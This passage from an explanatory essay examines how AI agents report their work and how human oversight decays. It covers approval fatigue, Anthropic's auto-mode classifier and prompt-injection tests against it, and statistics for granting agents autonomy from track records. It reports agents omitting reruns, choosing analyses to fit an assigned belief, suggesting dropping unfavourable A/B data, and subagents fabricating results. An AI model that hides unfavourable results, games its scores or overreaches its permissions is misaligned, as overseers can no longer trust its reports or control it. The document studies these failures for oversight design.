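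Both models wrote reports that suggested more success than this. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and submitted the best results, which makes a useless method look better by luck. If scores vary randomly around a fixed average, the best of ten will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above it. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). But its report mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's report left its reruns out.

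The transcripts show that both models recognised the reruns would inflate their scores, so ignorance is a poor explanation. Owen and Bye still can't say how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The omission of the reruns from the reports is particularly hard to interpret, because human researchers often leave discarded runs out of their papers too. A model could deliberately use reruns to get a good score and then omit them out of habit.

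*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found much better behaviour in another experiment. The researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. Each agent had six days and a $3,000 budget for using AI models. The main runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and the human authors rejected both of the papers it wrote.

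Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story. The agents started with attractive claims but replaced them with negative results when the evidence didn't support them. This surprised the researchers, because 7 of 11 collaborators had predicted before the experiment that the agent would cherry-pick its results or search for statistical significance. Subagents, to which the main agent delegated work, invented or misreported results five times. The main agent had been specifically instructed to check their work and caught all five cases.

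GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both studies. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with Sol, it registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding. In its report for Epoch AI, however, it left out its reruns. With so few runs, the difference could be chance, but the tasks also differed. Epoch asked models to beat a score, which reruns can raise by luck. Kirgis and colleagues asked for a publishable paper, and an AI reviewer read the drafts and could object to weak evidence. If the task affected what Sol reported, a fixed habit doesn't fully explain the missing reruns. A shop that judged its system by the number of patches approved would be giving it a task more like Epoch's.

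### Choosing an analysis to suit a belief

A belief can also influence which of several respectable analyses an agent reports. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same survey data and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. A short paragraph in the instructions gave half the agents a pro-immigration view and the other half an anti-immigration view. The researchers told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and did not tell any of them to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models, in ten rounds of ten, and then chose one to report.

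The two groups tended to report opposite effects. The gap between their average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views who had analysed the same data in an earlier study. A smaller gap remained even after the researchers scrambled the data to remove any real effect. Agents with opposing beliefs also disagreed about coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and weight.

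An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 analyses. Three human experts judged each analysis in a sample of 40, and at least two of the three passed 78% of them. Both sides' analyses passed at similar rates, so a reviewer who saw only one analysis would have had little reason to object.

In the full logs, the groups' first-round results were almost identical. They diverged as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next, and diverged further when the agents chose which model to report. For example, when simple models showed a small negative effect of immigration, an agent with the anti-immigration view treated it as a finding, while an agent with the pro-immigration view suspected that differences between countries were distorting the estimate and added controls for them. Either response would look reasonable in a report.

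Random error can't explain a gap that followed the stated belief so closely. The agents could plausibly have learned the habit from people, because human teams show the same pattern and the agents' reasoning resembles theirs. But the agents' gap in statistical significance was nearly nine times as large, so they didn't merely reproduce human behaviour. The experiment didn't require them to influence a reviewer, so it provides little evidence about strategy. It also can't show what a system believes when nobody assigns it a view. However, the trial with professional analysts showed that an agent can lean consistently one way without instructions.

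The person who asks the question can also slant the answer. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested prompts that ask an agent to confirm a published result. According to *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's coding agent Codex, such a prompt raised Codex's accuracy on reproducible findings from 62% to 74% but cut the share of irreproducible findings it detected from 90% to 60%. An engineer who writes "please confirm that this update is safe" may likewise get fewer false alarms but more missed problems.

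This has also happened in real use. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps people run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. The people running the tests wanted positive results, and in a number of sessions the agent suggested removing the days with unfavourable readings. The tool's operators now audit completed sessions for this.

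Here the agent selected evidence to suit its users, who could see what it was doing. The shop's team has a similar wish, because exempting library updates from review would save it time. If an engineer asks for evidence that the updates no longer need review, even a system that isn't seeking more freedom might pick the most favourable months from the updates' history.

Such searches are now very cheap. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, an agent tried 100 models and reported one in about 15 minutes, for $1.68. So a reviewer who sees one reassuring analysis can't assume the system tried only one. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes a statistical correction for results that an agent picked after looking at several models. The correction is possible because agents leave behind code that others can rerun.

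### Tests that nobody ran

An agent can disclose everything it did and still not have run the tests that matter most. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents rejected their most ambitious ideas after quick experiments on small data sets, which they had often picked by hand or generated artificially. One agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours, when the first method had shown some basic positive results, and ignored the other two. Another agent tried six approaches to a problem and, when they all failed, argued that no solution of that kind could exist, which the expert who graded its paper called "a huge leap".

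Both agents settled early on a negative result with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent, so lack of money wasn't the reason. Poor judgement seems more likely than strategy, because better experiments might have rescued the claims they gave up. Some collaborators, however, thought that settling so early was similar to gaming the task.

An honest report of too few tests can mislead the engineer nearly as much as a dishonest one. Suppose a patch has a bug that appears in one run out of ten. The system tests the patch three times and truthfully reports three passes. Such a patch would pass all three tests 73% of the time, and the chance of it passing every test falls below 5% only after 29 runs. Unless the engineer sets the number of runs herself, the system decides when to stop testing.

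## How reviewers' attention and skill decline

By December, the shop's engineer was approving patches within a few seconds. Real reviewers also get worse as they review more, a problem that people who automated factories and aircraft encountered long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that good automation leaves its human operator least ready to step in when it fails.

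Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial plants. Once a computer runs a plant, the operator's remaining jobs are to check that the computer is working properly and to take over when it isn't. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has only watched for years may correct the process as clumsily as a beginner. He also needs more skill than usual, because he takes over when something unusual has gone wrong. And he lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

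Bainbridge also cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, it is unclear how the operator could judge those decisions. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because people so rarely have to intervene.

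### Three problems with different cures

Reviewers of AI proposals can fail in at least three ways, which are easy to confuse because each ends with someone approving a bad proposal. Suppose the engineer approves a patch that sometimes refunds a customer twice. What would have prevented the mistake depends on why she made it:

- Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests for approval pile up. She would have caught the bug at nine in the morning, but this was her sixtieth patch of the day. She needs fewer requests.
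- Automation bias, which the EU's AI Act warns overseers about, is excessive trust in the machine. She would have approved this patch even if it had been the only one that day, because the description called it safe and every test was green. She needs a different display, such as one that shows what happens to a sample refund before it shows the system's verdict.
- Loss of skill means that she can no longer judge the patch. She is fresh, the display is clear, and she still misses the bug because she hasn't written any refund code for two years. She needs practice.

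These remedies can conflict. If the team shortens her queue by exempting easy patches from review, she is less tired, but she also sees less of the code and may find the remaining patches harder to judge.

### What people do with permission requests

The best data on approval fatigue come from Anthropic's Claude Code. By default, it used to ask the user before running a command or changing a file, which made it a proposal-only system for those actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a piece of work.

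As with the two kinds of rubber stamp, the approval rate could be high because most commands are harmless. The figure for plans at least shows that these users don't accept everything the agent suggests. But users often reject a plan just because they want something else, whereas few have a preference about how an agent lists the files in a folder.

To test whether people would stop a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the request didn't run that command, because only the text had changed. The testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

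Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would cause a drop like this, but part of it may instead reflect differences between testers, since those who click through quickly reach the fiftieth request sooner.

Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failures, however. Even early on, the testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands, so giving them fewer requests per session would at best have restored a catch rate of about 17%. Some may have arrived with a habit of clicking approve, formed over many months at work. That would still be approval fatigue, but a short break wouldn't fix it.

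The 80% catch rate in the shop example now looks optimistic. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the engineer would stop fewer than 3 of the 20 harmful patches a month, and at 5% she would stop one. But she has ten minutes for each patch and knows the software, whereas a tester who wants to get on with a task may spend a second or two on a permission request.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, 20.6% approved requests by default, and 47.7% believed they read requests carefully. One interviewee complained that reviewing each request defeats the purpose of a faster tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

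### Whether a better display would help

An experiment with a much higher catch rate suggests that the form of the request matters. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, for example by reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

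Several things made their job easier than the testers'. They read plain descriptions of each action, including the recipient or the amount of money, and saw technical names only if they clicked for more. The session was short, so they had little time to get tired. More than a third of the actions were ones they might want to refuse, compared with 2% in the shop. The actions were also milder than the commands in Anthropic's test. For example, most people were happy to let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as overreach but would alarm very few people.

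Yan also tested whether sending reviewers fewer requests helped. For some participants, an AI model approved 8 of the harmless actions and sent them the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach. These participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than those who saw all 18 actions. Fewer requests may not have helped because the day was too short for participants to tire.

Technical approval requests often omit what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and people's files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the file contains. Even a fully attentive user could therefore approve a disastrous action if they read only the request.

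A display can also reassure people too much. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people do programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily found faults that made an automatic check fail visibly, but often missed those that passed it, while remaining highly confident. Some made only general checks that couldn't have exposed the fault, while others saw evidence of it and misread it. This looks more like automation bias than fatigue, since people worked hardest at finding faults when the display showed that one existed. Making every fault visible, the obvious remedy, requires tests that can detect them all.

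It may also help to show people exactly what would change. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Those who inspected diffs (line-by-line lists of changes) were less likely to approve four kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to secret files, without a close look. Developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote differed little from the rest: 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67%. These are correlations between self-reported habits, so the developers who read diffs may simply be more cautious.

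### From exemptions to a new default

Many Claude Code users wrote standing exemptions, which are rules that let the agent take a kind of action without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a program can do almost anything. The share of users with exemptions was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped permission requests altogether.

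A user who clicks "don't ask again" at the sixtieth request may only be tired, so not every exemption is a considered judgement about risk. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. Yan's participants, who had far fewer requests, were much less willing to decide in advance. Thirty-five of them set a rule for each of four kinds of action, and of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask" and only 10 were "allow".

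People who had set rules still approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% among people who had set no rules and reviewed every action individually. It isn't clear why. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the danger.

Anthropic then made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, unless the user or an administrator had fixed a different setting. In this mode, a separate AI model examines the actions that could do real damage and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. Everything else goes ahead without a person's approval. Users can switch back. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps, which would extend the change beyond programming.

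This is a real example of a growing permission set. A user who had kept the old default no longer has to click to approve thousands of actions. But the change tightened permissions for users who had already exempted nearly everything, because auto mode suspends their broadest exemptions and sends those commands to the automated check.

An agent with no aims at all would have ended up with the same permissions. The product made it ask for approval, and nearly all its requests were harmless, so users saved time by approving them without reading, and then by exempting whole classes of command. Anthropic found that user approval stopped few dangerous commands and replaced it with a check that stopped more and interrupted users less.

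Cursor, a coding tool that competes with Anthropic's, also has an automated reviewer, and only about 7% of chats that use the reviewer now interrupt the user.

### A better check, or control given up

On one reading, Anthropic replaced a weak check with a better one. Human testers and the automated check judged the same 1,053 commands, so their errors can be compared directly. The automated check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. It missed 116, and testers caught only 6 of those, so they were of little use even as a backup. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89% for the automated check alone.

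The same pattern seems to appear in real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

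The other reading is that people gave up control because the designers made it so hard to exercise. Anthropic compared its automated check with ordinary permission requests, which were a poor form of review. A command in technical shorthand that interrupts someone for the fiftieth time in an hour is not a fair test of human judgement. Anthropic's users reject 39% of plans, and Yan's participants blocked more than half of the overreach when they could read what it was. Anthropic's test can't show how well people would review ten well-described requests a day.

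Each reading seems partly right. On this evidence, the old requests gave little protection, and someone who relied on them is probably safer now. But the finding that people stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands comes from people using one particular display, so it would be a poor reason to remove human review where the reviewer has time, knowledge and readable material. The shop's queue of patches could be such a case.

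Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering account, reports that the automated check also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the missed cases, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change, for instance, hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says in the account that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it repeated that advice in August.

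The check sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but engineers removed the agent's explanations so that the agent "can't talk the classifier into making a bad call". This deals with one problem from earlier sections, because the check can reject an action on grounds that the agent didn't supply. However, the check is still a model from the same company as the agent, so the two may share some blind spots.

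Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and fewer interruptions let the agent work for longer. In its August announcement, it advertises that auto mode users on its business plans submit about 25% more code changes. The experiment also took place in a practice environment, where approving a dangerous command couldn't harm the testers, and they might have been more careful with their own files. On the other hand, they knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. Willison (2026), a software developer, accepts in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the new check would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related security claims.

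### From approving to interrupting

A more favourable account of what happens to reviewers appeared six months earlier, in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). This February study analysed millions of interactions with Anthropic's models. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

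Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, and they step in when something goes wrong. On this view, experienced users are still overseeing the agent. The study adds that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and it advises policymakers not to require human approval of every action. The new default in August fits that advice.

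The rise in interruptions is evidence that experienced users don't simply stop caring, but it is weak evidence that they catch dangerous actions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which summarises the study, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Most of these reasons concern getting the work done. Even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption.

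Interrupting the agent also comes too late for some mistakes, such as deleting a customer database, even if an engineer is watching. Only 0.8% of actions in the study appeared to be irreversible, which is reassuring for most work, but those are the actions that asking for approval beforehand is meant to prevent.

Wu and colleagues surveyed developers and found that those who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and didn't use more safeguards to make up for it. This is evidence against the idea that experienced users move their attention to where it counts, because users doing that should look harder at the requests that remain. The survey can't show whether the greater autonomy or the lighter review came first, and someone who trusts agents would do both from the start. The February study has a similar weakness, because people who reach 750 sessions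 are those who liked the product enough to stay.

### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that oversight "degrades the overseer". A good overseer needs attention, critical judgement, an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing, and expertise in the task. Agents produce more plans, commands and explanations than anyone can follow, so overseers get tired and fall back on shortcuts such as trusting fluent text. They also get less practice at the task because the agent does the work. Over time, they become worse at overseeing, while the agents become more capable and harder to follow. They add that if developers train agents on tired people's approvals, the agents may learn to produce whatever tired people approve.

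The evidence is fairly good that attention declines within a session, since the testers' catch rate fell by more than two thirds. The evidence about habits over months is suggestive, since a third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents admitted to becoming less careful and exemptions were spreading quickly. But people also check less when a tool has proved reliable, which is sensible in Aghion and Tirole's model. A sensible reduction in checking should still leave people able to notice a clearly dangerous command, so the 5% figure is more troubling than the 97% figure.

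Loss of skill has the least evidence in this setting. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study of doctors exposed to AI during colonoscopies, and early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI. Both concern people who use AI to do a task rather than judge proposals all day, although users of coding agents do both. The evidence for programmers is mostly personal reports. One interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues that "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". A convincing test would measure how well the same reviewers find bugs without help before and after a year of approving an agent's patches.

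Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions while a plan is still running. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that adaptation will fail, and the February study may have recorded some adaptation. Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. They reply that explanations can mislead people and that no display cures the tiredness of a long session. A third is that agents will become reliable enough to need no oversight. They reply that this assumes advances nobody has yet demonstrated, while safety rules depend on human oversight now.

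Mitchell and colleagues suggest remedies for all three problems. To reduce fatigue, they suggest reserving approval for decisions that need human judgement, grouping related actions into one review, and enforcing breaks. To counter automation bias, they suggest adding deliberate friction, for example by having the reviewer record her own view before she sees the agent's. To preserve skill, they want people to do the underlying task regularly without AI, or to rotate between assisted and unassisted work. Bainbridge similarly suggested in 1983 that operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting errors, as Pistillo and colleagues do.

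Telling reviewers about the danger probably isn't enough to make them review closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests.

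Friction and practice take time, which the company hoped to save. If the shop's engineer reviewed 1,000 patches a month and spent five minutes before opening each one writing down what she would do, that would add about 83 hours a month. Doing so for one patch in ten would add about 8. Writing 10 patches a month herself, at three hours each, would take another 30 hours. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI.

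An automated check reduces reviewers' fatigue but also gives them less practice. In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval after the check has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user then has to take over while the agent keeps attempting things that look dangerous, though she may not have followed the work for an hour. Her position is very close to that of Bainbridge's plant operator. An engineer who still writes some of her own patches would be better prepared to take over, but her employer has less reason to pay for that practice as the check improves.

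## Track records as grounds for more autonomy

After a year, the shop's log holds about 12,000 changes, and nearly all of them seem to have gone well. Sooner or later someone on the team will ask why an engineer still has to approve them. The argument for dropping some approvals usually runs like this:

1. The system's past proposals went well.
2. The record of them is complete.
3. Future proposals will resemble past ones.
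4. So the team can drop some approvals.

### How much a clean run proves

Suppose the log records 300 library updates in a row without a failure. If each update fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At p = 1%, that chance is about 5%, so a failure rate of 1% or more would produce a run this clean at most about one time in twenty. This is what statisticians mean by 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n cases with no failures, and it works well when n is above 30.

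Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or even no complications from keyhole operations. By this rule, a surgeon with 60 complication-free operations can rule out only complication rates above 5%.

The shop's limit of 1% isn't very reassuring either. In the running example, 2 of every 400 library updates are harmful, and at that rate, 300 updates would still all be clean about 22% of the time. The team would need 600 clean updates to show that the rate is below 0.5%. A single failure among 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

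The limit is also valid only if the team chose the class before looking at the results. Suppose the shop has ten classes of change, each with a true failure rate of 1%. Each class has about a 5% chance of a clean run of 300, but there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten will have one. If the team searches the log for a class with a clean run and exempts it, that class may have been lucky rather than safer than the others.

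Repeated cases are weaker evidence than new ones. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it published a test by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, that covered 72 scenarios in which outside content was meant to turn an agent against its user. The firm ran each scenario ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three recent Anthropic models in auto mode. The upper limit on the success rate is 0.4% if those attempts are 720 independent cases, but 4% if every repeat of a scenario would turn out the same way, because there are then only 72 cases.

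### Failures missing from the record

The rule of three assumes that someone notices every failure. In the running example, reviewers who catch harmful changes at the same 13.6% rate as Anthropic's testers stop about 3 of the month's 20. Suppose the team later traces problems to one in five of the remaining 17, which adds 3 or 4. The record then shows about 6 failures instead of 20.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they try to show that a disease has disappeared from a region, because their tests miss some infections. The calculation in *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, which concerns a tapeworm infection, multiplies the expected number of cases by the share that the test detects. If the shop's record includes a share s of all failures, and no false alarms, the upper limit after n cases with none on record becomes:

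3 / (n × s)

Here s = 0.136 + 0.864 × 0.2, or about 0.31, so after 300 changes with no recorded failure, the limit is about 3.2% instead of 1%. Those 300 changes are only as informative as 93 changes in which the team would have noticed every failure.

| Reviewers' catch rate | Failures on record, out of 20 | Upper limit after 300 changes with none on record |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 1.0% |
| 80% | 17 | 1.2% |
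| 13.6% | 6 | 3.2% |
| 5% | 5 | 4.2% |

If 2% of a system's changes are harmful and the team catches 13.6% of the harmful ones, the system has a 16% chance of making 300 changes without a recorded failure. If the team caught every harmful change, that chance would be about 0.2%.

The correction needs a value for s, which the team can't get from the log. An average can also be misleading, because some failures are much easier to notice than others. Customers complain quickly about a double charge, but a security hole may go unnoticed until a criminal uses it. If the team finds 90% of double charges and 2% of security holes, a clean run of 300 limits the rate of double charges to about 1.1%, but limits the rate of security holes only to about 50%.

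When a medical trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they followed for how long. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises drug companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from voluntary reports. The shop's log of complaints and bug reports is the same kind of evidence. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where no respondents report a burglary. If 99% of residents responded, burglary is probably rare there, but if only 10% did, the lack of reports is much weaker evidence of that.

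### Easy cases and changed conditions

Even a complete record can mislead if it contains too few of the relevant cases. Suppose the 300 clean changes consist of 285 edits to page text and 15 changes to the database. The 1% limit on the overall failure rate then mostly describes text edits. For database changes alone, 15 clean cases are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%. A team that wants to exempt database changes should count only database changes.

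Easy cases can dominate a record without anyone planning it. Since most of Claude Code's permission requests are probably harmless, a user could approve hundreds of them and learn almost nothing about how the agent handles a dangerous task. In a repair shop, a system that proposes only the jobs it can do well will also have a better record than one that attempts the hard repairs the shop needs.

In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) distinguishes evidence that is valid from evidence that applies to the present case. A trading agent may have passed sound tests in a calm market. If the market then becomes chaotic, the test results are still valid but no longer justify letting the agent trade alone, so its authority should shrink even though the agent hasn't changed.

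The agent may change as well. Zhang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* that agents now store memories, acquire skills and hand work to other agents after someone has granted them permissions. A coding agent might save untrusted text as a rule for future work, or replace a local test with one that sends data over the network. The permission stays in force, although the user evaluated an earlier version. Even if the agent stays the same, its task can change. A long clean record of editing and testing is little evidence of how an agent will behave when it publishes the result.

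Dropping review also changes the conditions. Every outcome in the shop's log came from the system and a reviewer together. If the engineer often corrected small mistakes before approving patches, and the log doesn't include her corrections, then some of the successes credited to the system depended on her work.

### Proposals with no outcome

The log contains outcomes only for the patches someone approved. Nobody knows what the rejected patches would have done, or how much the shop lost through repairs the system never proposed. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a known result. A judge deciding bail, for example, learns whether the people she releases come back for trial, but not whether the people she detains would have.

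Suppose the system proposes 100 database changes. The engineer rejects the 30 that look riskiest and approves the other 70, which all turn out fine. By the rule of three, the failure rate for changes like those 70 is probably below 4.3%. Based on this record, the team exempts all database changes from review. Changes like the 30 she rejected will now go live too, and the log has no outcomes for those. If half of them are harmful, at least 15% of all database changes will be harmful.

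The log can also make the system look worse than it is. The engineer may have rejected 30 good changes because she disliked how they were written, and nothing in the log would show that they were good. Running the rejected patches on a copy of the shop would supply some of the missing outcomes, but none for proposals the system never made.

### Reviewers whose standards move

Where outcomes are slow or hard to judge, teams often use the AI system's approval rate instead. If an engineer approved 90% of the system's patches in January and 96% in June, the system may have improved, or she may have become more lenient.

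The best-known attempt to separate the two in this setting is a Duke University study, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025). It had 63 researchers rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a published paper. The published idea was the same both times, so any change in its rating had to come from the researchers, who didn't know that an idea would be repeated.

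An earlier version of the paper reported a systematic rise in the ratings. The revised version, from March 2026, gives much weaker evidence of a rise. The repeated idea gained 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but the gain was not statistically significant (P = 0.121), and whether it became significant depended on how the analysis treated outliers. Another 24 people rated each of seven ideas twice, and their ratings rose by only 0.13 points, which could also be chance.

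The better-supported finding is that individual ratings were unreliable. Agreement between a person's two ratings of the same idea was 0.59 on a correlation-like measure where 1 is perfect. One person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that their opinion had changed. The study is therefore decent evidence that a single round of expert approval is an unreliable measure of quality. Its evidence that exposure to AI proposals makes experts more lenient is poor, especially since it had no comparison group that didn't see AI-generated ideas.

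Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI evaluator to the first round's ratings and used it to pick the AI ideas for the second. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the unchanged idea gained more than that. Subtracting each person's change on the unchanged idea eliminated the improvement (−0.16, 95% interval −0.77 to 0.45). The interval is wide enough that there may have been a real improvement. Each correction relied on one person's two ratings of one idea, so it added a lot of noise.

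Their method would still be useful in the shop. Every few months, the team could put some old patches back in the queue, disguised so that the engineer doesn't recognise them. If her approval rate rises from 90% to 96% on new patches and from 90% to 95% on the repeated ones, then about five of the six points probably come from a change in her, not in the system.

### What the dropped approvals were worth

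Even if all three premises were true, the team would still need to know how much protection it would lose without review before drawing the conclusion. That loss depends on the reviewers as well as the system.

In the running example, reviewers spend about 67 hours checking the month's 400 library updates, 2 of which are harmful. If they catch 80% of harmful updates, they stop 1.6 that month, or one for about every 42 hours of review. If they catch 13.6%, they stop roughly one every four months, or one for about every 245 hours of review. Poor review therefore makes the record less trustworthy, which is a reason to keep approvals, but it also makes the approvals less valuable, which is a reason to drop them.

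A team in this position could reasonably exempt library updates from review and spend the 67 hours on something that catches more. It should explain that it did this because its review wasn't stopping much, not because the system had proved reliable. Only the second reason would justify extending the exemption to payments. Anthropic's switch to auto mode rested mainly on the claim that review wasn't stopping much.

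### Rules for extending freedom by evidence

Several proposals from 2026 would replace a team's general impression with a rule. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes a contract that fixes in advance how an agent's permissions may change in response to particular evidence. This would prevent a team from searching the log for whichever class has the cleanest run.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would give agents standing permission for routine, easily reversed tasks if they have verifiable attributes such as safety certificates and a reputation score above some threshold. High-stakes work would need permissions that adjust to the risk, and agents would automatically lose permissions when they no longer qualified. The scheme assumes that whoever supplies the score measured the right thing. For example, anyone could verify that an engineer approved 12,000 of an agent's patches, but if she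 had stopped reading them, a score based on that number would mostly measure her habit of approving them.

Zhang and Zhang assume much less. They note that the session that would gain from wider permissions often produces its own test results, error rates and history. In their model, the user sets a fixed ceiling on the agent's authority when granting permission. The agent's authority can shrink at any time and can grow up to the ceiling when specified evidence arrives, but good performance cannot raise the ceiling. For example, if the ceiling covers only library updates and page text, ten years of perfect updates would not give the agent access to payments.

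This guarantee is only as strict as the ceiling. If the agent can produce the qualifying evidence itself, the user should assume that it may reach everything the ceiling allows. For any stricter guarantee, Zhang and Zhang require at least one piece of evidence that the session can't create, such as an independent evaluation or a new human signature. For a proposal-only system, the signature is also the weak point, because the system can propose that the team sign a new grant with a higher ceiling.

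Shajari also caps the agent's authority and makes any authority below the cap reversible. If the agent's trading limit shrinks while an order is in a queue, the order has to pass a new check, even if the trade was already permitted. The evidence comes from outside monitoring and evaluation tools, so the scheme depends on those tools detecting changes. Shajari has tested it only with a simulated broker.

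Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, offers the most mathematical rule. Instead of accepting or rejecting an AI's recommendation, an organisation mixes it with one from a reference process that it has validated independently:

action = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

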